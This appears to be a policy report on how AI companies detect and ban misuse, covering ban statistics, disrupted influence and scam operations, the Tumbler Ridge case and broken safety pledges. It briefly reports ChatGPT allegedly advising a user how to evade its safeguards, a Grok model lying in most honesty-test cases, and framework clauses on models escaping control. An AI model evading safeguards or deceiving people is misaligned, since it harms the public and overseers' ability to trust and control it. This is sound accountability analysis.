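Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and about 690,000 in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
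|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The jump in account bans in 2026 is good evidence that Anthropic can enforce its rules on a very large scale. It could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, or many more automated attempts to open accounts, and the published totals don't separate these causes. The totals count accounts, so one person with a thousand accounts could add a thousand bans.

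The ban figures may not measure the same thing throughout. In its 2025 publications, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, its description also included breaches of its other terms and its country restrictions.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in 2026, to almost 11 percent, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. It may have banned people more hastily or reviewed their appeals more generously. If bans that were not appealed were mistaken at the same rate, the number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much lower, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some of them may move to a competitor instead.

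A company could estimate how many dangerous accounts it has missed by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose the first team finds 900 dangerous accounts and the second finds 600, including 540 that the first team also found. The first team has found 90 percent of the second team's accounts. If it has found the same share of all dangerous accounts, there are about 1,000 in total and it has missed about 100. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same accounts, as they might with those of skilled criminals. An outside examiner with access to the records could act as the second team.

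### Operations that companies have disrupted

Companies also publish threat reports, which cover far fewer cases than the ban counts but describe who the users seemed to be and what they did. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. These included networks running scams, spreading covert propaganda and developing malicious software.

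Anthropic and Google publish threat reports too. In 2025, Anthropic released two general reports and a separate one on what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. That June, OpenAI welcomed the other companies' reports and described itself as "only one part of the world of AI".

Some of the disruptions in OpenAI's reports required considerable investigation. In one case, OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts used to write phishing emails and improve malicious software. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of hackers whom the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI could make the match because other companies had published their findings.

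An investigation can also begin with a provider's own data and lead beyond it. In August 2026, OpenAI was investigating AI-written social media posts when it found a much larger Russian operation (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The operation had built a supposed research institute in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and published the connections, which other companies and researchers could use.

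In the same month, OpenAI acted against a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the company banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, which makes it harder to return to the service than a ban alone does.

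These cases are evidence that a company can do something about misuse by itself. OpenAI has found professional criminals and organized groups with government links, including people who tried to hide their location. But it chooses which cases to publish, and it has a stake in some of them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group blamed AI data centers for rising electricity prices, and the other was linked to false claims that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI may have identified both groups correctly, but it was reporting on critics of its own company and industry.

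### Whether a ban prevents harm

It is harder to establish what would have happened without a ban. OpenAI says it found no evidence that its models gave the hackers in its October 2025 report abilities they could not have obtained elsewhere. The models refused openly malicious requests, so one Russian-speaking developer asked for pieces of code that had legitimate uses and probably assembled them into malicious software outside ChatGPT.

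OpenAI calls such requests a gray zone. If the developer could have found this code on public websites, the ban only made getting it less convenient. That can still matter to a criminal business, which depends on working quickly and cheaply, but it matters less than stopping an attack.

A provider may learn a great deal about a scam before it bans the scammers, but very little afterward. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and write daily reports on their victims, and they ran an automated chatbot through OpenAI's API. OpenAI estimated that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Most of the evidence came from what the scammers had typed, which OpenAI could not verify. After closing their accounts, OpenAI could no longer see whether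 they had stopped, switched to another model or gone back to writing the messages by hand. A bank, a social media company or the police would be better placed to find out.

In other cases there is evidence that the harmful activity continued. OpenAI banned a small group of ChatGPT accounts used to write posts supporting China's territorial claims and opposing Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found that part of the same network had kept operating on the social media platform X after the ban. OpenAI had no power over the operators' accounts there.

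A model's refusal can have an equally limited effect. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to improve the writing. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found matching posts on several websites.

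Few people saw those posts. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the user's own account, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. If the campaign failed, it was probably largely because of those removals and its own poor quality. By returning to ChatGPT, the user gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to harass Chinese dissidents.

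A propaganda operation may also depend very little on AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. The Russian operators created a research center and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these employees produced much of the center's published research themselves. The center could keep its staff and website even if OpenAI banned the operators.

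### Operators who return or use several models

OpenAI's reports describe several banned groups that came back. In October 2024, the company exposed a Russian operation called Stop News, which ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. By the following year, OpenAI had banned new accounts working for the same operation. This time the operators made fewer images with ChatGPT and used it mainly to write text and video scripts. They also asked it for prompts, apparently to use in another company's video generator, which OpenAI could not identify.

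OpenAI caught the group twice, which suggests that its investigators can recognize past offenders. But the operators had time to produce new material before the second ban, and OpenAI could not remove them from the video service. Individual users can also return after a ban, as one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did before a shooting.

The clearest example of movement between providers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. The following year Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and OpenAI linked it to the same people. OpenAI says it could make the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed account. By then both companies had acted, and OpenAI might never have found the link if Anthropic had closed the accounts without publishing.

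The Chinese-language group that wrote phishing emails also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so, because any later use of DeepSeek would not appear in OpenAI's records.

Blocking a whole country has similar limits. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, yet both groups in its June 2026 report reached the service through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. One group also uploaded a document about evading detection on Facebook, which recommended keeping backup accounts. OpenAI found that an X account linked to the other group had reused images from the campaign against Marcos, but it judged this evidence too weak to prove that the same people ran both operations.

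These cases show that users move between providers, but not how often. OpenAI reports increasingly finding users who seem to rely on several models. Some of that increase could come from better investigation, and some from the growing number of good models. The companies have not published the share of banned users who later appear on other services, and no single company could calculate it from its own data.

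### Fraudulent accounts, resold access and open-weight models

One customer can use a very large number of accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic has tied roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. A detector that keeps a separate inventory for each account, as Magnet does, would capture only a small part of such an effort. Anthropic evidently linked the accounts in some other way, so a provider can discover coordination on its own service. But it has no comparable way to examine accounts that the same organization may hold with other companies.

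A reseller opens accounts with a provider and charges other people to use them. The provider may know the reseller's payment details but not who is using the account, and that person could be someone it has already banned. Many unrelated customers may also share one account, which would mix their requests in its history and weaken detection methods that assume one user per account. Banning the account may only send the customers to another reseller.

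Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, warned on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were using software originally designed for authorized security tests, which lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. They combined it with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

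Unlike the companies' threat reports, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* drew on what organizations in several sectors had told the agency about attacks, so the NCSC could learn of misuse that no AI provider had detected. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer does not appear in any developer's count of banned accounts, but may still leave traces on the victim's network.

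The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools did not give them abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. OpenAI similarly found that its models mostly helped hackers with work they already knew how to do. Potential victims can therefore still protect themselves with ordinary security measures, even when no AI company can stop the attacker.

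The finding does not show what share of attacks used open-weight models and what share used resold access to a commercial model. This matters because a provider could investigate and close a reseller's accounts, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Some attackers may also have used ordinary accounts without their provider noticing.

Providers' own enforcement still has value despite open-weight models, because many people with bad intentions continue to choose commercial services. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT for planning and editing, even while describing police teams that were experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm that description. The Chinese groups that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 also got around its regional block, although capable Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI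 could not determine why they preferred its service.

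## The Tumbler Ridge case: a banned user who came back

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier but had not told the police. The case shows what can happen after a provider catches someone, which detection tests and counts of banned accounts don't measure.

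### The ban and the second account

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it to determine whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user's posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

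OpenAI's monitoring had worked up to this point. It had picked out one account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, which is evidence against the broadest form of the claim that a single company sees too little.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognizing people who return after a ban missed it. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police about it. OpenAI's records therefore probably linked the account to that person, though O'Leary did not say how, or whether any classifier had flagged the second account's conversations.

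The earlier calculation about a user who tries five providers assumed that a ban keeps the user out of the service that imposed it, but in this case the user got back into the same service. Magnet tracks each account separately, so it would also have failed to link the user's new account to the banned one.

### The old threshold and the new one

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioral and law-enforcement experts and loosened its criteria. It now looks for a credible and imminent risk rather than credible and imminent planning.

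OpenAI had begun this work "several months" before the letter, so apparently before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force, the company could have applied them to accounts it had banned for violence, a far smaller group than all its users. O'Leary did not mention such a review.

The word "imminent" also remains in the new test. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack, so if the new test covers that account, the company must be using the word loosely. That may be wise, but outsiders cannot tell what the new threshold is. In April, OpenAI said its investigators use "structured criteria" to assess the risk in serious cases, but it did not list them. Futurism pointed out that the AI industry has no agreed threshold for reporting, so another company could read the same conversation and decide differently.

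O'Leary's other promises included a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Canadian ministers had summoned the company two days earlier and asked for the police contact. Political pressure therefore produced some change without a law, but OpenAI faces no penalty for breaking these promises.

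### What OpenAI could and could not do

OpenAI could read what the user typed, but it could not interview relatives, search a house or find out whether the user had access to a gun. It had no power to make anyone answer questions, and it could not stop the user from using other companies' chatbots.

OpenAI argues that the lawsuits belong in a Canadian court because the attack involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Those institutions may have known things about the user that OpenAI did not, and the police had powers that the company lacked.

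The case supports the claim that a company has too little power to stop a dangerous person by itself. But OpenAI could have made up for much of this by calling the police. It could also have caught the second account and treated the user's return as a reason to review the June decision.

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack. A call in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to investigate. Nobody can now establish whether they would have found weapons or arranged help, or would have visited, found no crime and closed the file.

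Hindsight also makes the original decision look easier than it may have been. The public knows about this account because of what its owner later did. Judging the old threshold fairly requires knowing how many users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. O'Leary gave neither that number nor an estimate of how many more people the company would report to the police under the new criteria. The case proves that a banned user can return and go on to kill. A single case cannot establish how often that happens, or whether a lower threshold would prevent enough violence to justify the false positives.

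### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of an injured girl had already sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March, alleging that it had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing (Fortune, 2026).

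Seven families filed suits in California in April, and thirty people who were present at the attack filed their own on September 2. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, accusing it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The plaintiffs in the September suits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Kwon added that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes,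 Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended telling the RCMP.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| The flag in June 2025 | An automated system detected the account, and OpenAI banned it after human review | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| The risk | OpenAI did not identify credible and imminent planning | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police |
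| The decision | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
| The second account | OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed it | The ban was easy to evade, and OpenAI's own help page explained how |

The last allegation, as described in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), is that a customer service article told people with deactivated accounts they could register again immediately with a different email address or a variation of the old one. If that advice applied to people banned for violence, OpenAI was undermining its own bans.

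The dispute over what investigators recommended matters most for judging whether a company can police itself. If investigators wanted to call the police and executives with other priorities refused, an independent decision-maker might have prevented the mistake. But if the investigators themselves thought the risk was too low, an outsider reading the same conversations might have agreed. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is that only people who profit from the technology examine its safety systems. He describes the arrangement fairly, but his account doesn't establish what happened in June 2025.

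### An untested duty to warn

British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in California on September 21. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The suit's eight claims have the same headings as the first eight in one of the families' suits. The province wants OpenAI to pay for public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. It is relying on ordinary California law, whereas it sued tobacco and opioid companies under statutes written for the purpose.

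The first claim in British Columbia's lawsuit is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. The claim draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist whose patient had killed a woman. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has reason to believe a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the person at risk. No court had applied this duty to an AI company when British Columbia sued.

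The comparison has some force because OpenAI, like a therapist, received private statements that outsiders could not see, and its trained staff assessed them for danger. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a written record. The patient in *Tarasoff* also had a particular victim in mind, whereas OpenAI has not acknowledged finding an identifiable target in the conversations.

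In case this argument fails, the province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly, and that it was negligent in supplying ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse.

A victory for the plaintiffs would give AI companies a financial reason to report dangerous users. But these claims depend largely on what a company knew or promised, so a company might instead reduce its legal risk by monitoring less, promising less or keeping fewer records. A law that required a minimum level of monitoring would remove the incentive to monitor less, but users would lose some privacy.

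In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that most of the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. The province's attorney general at the time replied that OpenAI had made the crucial decision in the United States.

### Outsiders' struggle to see the evidence

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, and the company refused. The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, had also asked for information after the attack. When OpenAI did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI then asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation concerns ChatGPT's use of personal information and the potential for its answers to influence behavior,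 so it may never address whether OpenAI should have called the police.

The California court has moved faster. On December 3, a federal judge refused to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. The judge found these arguments inadequate and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. For now, the order excludes conversations about weapons and explosives.

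The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, but they cannot show who at OpenAI made the decision about the police or why. Mother Jones reported this fall that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to get around its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI's failures included the model's behavior as well as that decision.

Getting this far took almost ten months and a court order. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since it was protecting private conversations and the police were still investigating. But it was also withholding evidence about its own conduct, and a government request was not enough to obtain that evidence.

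### The privacy objection to wider reporting

After the attack, some Canadian politicians wanted AI companies to report more users. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that this would mean surveillance of private conversations. A chatbot exchange has no audience, so it is less like a public post than like an email, a text message or a search query. If the law protects those from routine monitoring, Geist sees no reason to protect chatbot conversations less.

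The Online Harms Act, an earlier Canadian bill that never passed, exempted private messages and generally did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government cited both limits as reasons the bill respected constitutional rights. It had added them after widespread criticism of a 2021 proposal for active monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Critics warned that companies would report too much lawful speech.

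The incentives make that warning plausible. A company that fails to report a future killer may face lawsuits and public anger, while a mistaken report mostly harms the innocent person reported. That person may have confided violent thoughts to a chatbot because they wanted help. If people in distress learn that a conversation could lead to a police visit, some may stop talking about their distress at all.

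OpenAI already scans conversations, so its users have lost some privacy even without a reporting law. But OpenAI can only close an account, whereas the police can question or arrest someone. A reporting law could also force companies to monitor users when they would prefer not to. Geist proposes a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Such a law might have exposed OpenAI's old threshold to criticism before the attack, but it would not have required the company to call anyone.

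Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, is more open to a reporting duty. She told The Canadian Press that the police should investigate real concerns about people's safety even when a threat isn't imminent. But she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable", because the police lack the capacity and would receive many reports about harmless behavior.

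Laidlaw also expected that a legal minimum would probably be similar to the policy OpenAI said it already had. A law with OpenAI's old threshold would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because it would have allowed the same decision. It could still have held every provider to one standard and let someone outside the company check how staff applied it.

### Canada's Bill C-34

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced a broader bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which would require operators of AI chatbots to reduce the risk that their products encourage self-harm, suicide or serious violence. It would also create a Digital Safety Commission with the power to demand documents and summon witnesses. The maximum fine would be 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary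 by the law firm Torys.

That summary lists no duty to report dangerous users to the police. The bill does require emergency measures in a crisis. *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes these as intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol might direct the user to a helpline or require a call to the police. Much depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important issues to those regulations.

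The bill is not yet law. In early December it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, where the responsible minister cited Tumbler Ridge in its defense. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes to the bill. Unless Parliament or the new commission adds a reporting rule, AI companies may still decide for themselves whether to report a user, the decision for which Altman apologized.

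## Whether companies have kept their published safety commitments

AI companies publish safety promises and usually some account of what they did. Researchers have scored companies on this public record, and campaigners have searched it for broken promises. Both can miss cases where a company kept or broke a promise without disclosing it.

### Proof of the promises made to the White House

The White House had no system for checking whether companies kept the voluntary commitments it began collecting in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this for each of the 16 companies that eventually signed. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models and whether it reported the models' limitations. They then looked for evidence in what the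 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

On average, the companies had public proof for 53 percent of the 30 questions. OpenAI had it for 25, Anthropic for 24, Google for 23 and Microsoft for 22. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had it for four.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a company could lose points by not disclosing something it did. This matters most for the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that figure doesn't match its scores for individual companies.) Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defenses, but some disclosure is possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each had public proof for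 two of the three security questions.

The scoring was generous in other places. Most companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

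Two researchers scored every company on every question, and their first answers matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 76 percent. If they had guessed at random in similar proportions, they would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. For example, a company that commits to "empowering trust and safety teams" has not said how much money or authority those teams will get.

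High scores also don't prove that the promises changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

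The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to assess nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessment covered 37 indicators in six areas and used public material and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows some of the experts' grades alongside the White House scores.

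| Company | White House questions with public proof (2024) | Overall grade (2026) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | B- |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | D |
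| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | D- |

These grades measure the experts' opinion of a company's practices, not whether the company keeps its commitments. A company that promised almost nothing and kept that promise would still get an F. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's marks confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split. The panel also isn't detached from the disputes. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety framework.

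Apart from its grades, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made their restraint depend on what competitors do, as the theory of safety races predicts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

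### What OpenAI's framework obliges OpenAI to do

A company can also easily keep promises that require very little of it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework line by line. It classifies actions by OpenAI's leaders, Safety Advisory Group and board as allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded. The paper defines a demand as something nobody can work around.

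One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it contains requests but no demands. The framework provides for regular testing of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These cover only a few of the 24 categories in an MIT catalog of AI risks. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group, sets the budget for the work and can reject the group's advice. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" to delay a decision. The board may reverse a decision but is not required to.

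OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than allowing OpenAI to match the least careful company, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

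Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework demands nothing, partly because they reason that it is "nothing more than a PDF file", which leaders can ignore. By that standard, no written policy demands anything until someone enforces it. The criticism that the framework covers few risks is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI designed it for the most severe harms and tests for some others separately. The finding about the chief executive's power is better supported, since it follows directly from the text. The Future of Life Institute's panel likewise recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

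### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes four of its cases from 2025 and 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group looks for broken promises and argues for stronger outside standards, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. It also relies on public documents and whatever the companies choose to tell it.

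In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place and had therefore breached California's new AI law.

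OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. The company's tests had indicated, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

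The rule is in a table with separate columns for abilities, dangers and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the dangers column, where OpenAI explains how a model might escape the company's controls. The safeguards column has no such condition. A second table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. The critics' reading therefore fits the wording better. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the rule's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to escape.

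Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But improvement does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in another test by Irregular, an outside security company.

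The rule also applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, rather than to public release. An outsider would have to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, and under what controls, to establish a violation. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by rewriting the clause before it had a model the clause might apply to.

### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework commits the company to new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's rule covers any material increase in performance, and this one seems to qualify, even though some of it may come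 from the extra thinking time and solving puzzles is not in itself dangerous.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its updated Deep Think. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

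If that inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and the public spent a week using a new model while Google pointed to tests of an older one. That would still not prove a breach, because Google promised to evaluate the update and its second answer suggests that it did. The Midas Project's complaint is strongest as an objection to secrecy, since readers have only the spokesperson's word that the tests took place and covered the right dangers.

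### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. The framework contains an unusually definite rule. If a model lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, xAI will not release it.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on a computer with little supervision. A coding assistant that falsely reports having fixed a security flaw could do harm.

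This is the clearest apparent breach of the four because there is a number on each side of a limit, and the rule as Gallagher describes it does not include the exemption. If xAI thought the test was unsuitable for coding models, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier.

A definite rule may still require little. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the limit even though it lied in 49 percent of the test.

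### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety requirements.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

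Karnofsky describes, as an insider, the conflict of interest a company faces when it judges its own compliance. A pledge that discourages a company from finding danger can do harm, and dropping its pledge may make Anthropic's risk assessments more candid. But Anthropic also gave up what it had promised to do if it found danger. If someone outside the company had decided whether its models crossed the thresholds, Anthropic could have kept the pledge with less temptation to understate what the models could do. An outside judge would not have solved Kaplan's problem, because a pause would still have helped Anthropic's competitors.

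The replacement policy does include the published Risk Reports and the provisions for outside review described earlier. The Future of Life Institute's panel credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but urged it to reverse what the panel called the "walk-back" on pausing. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

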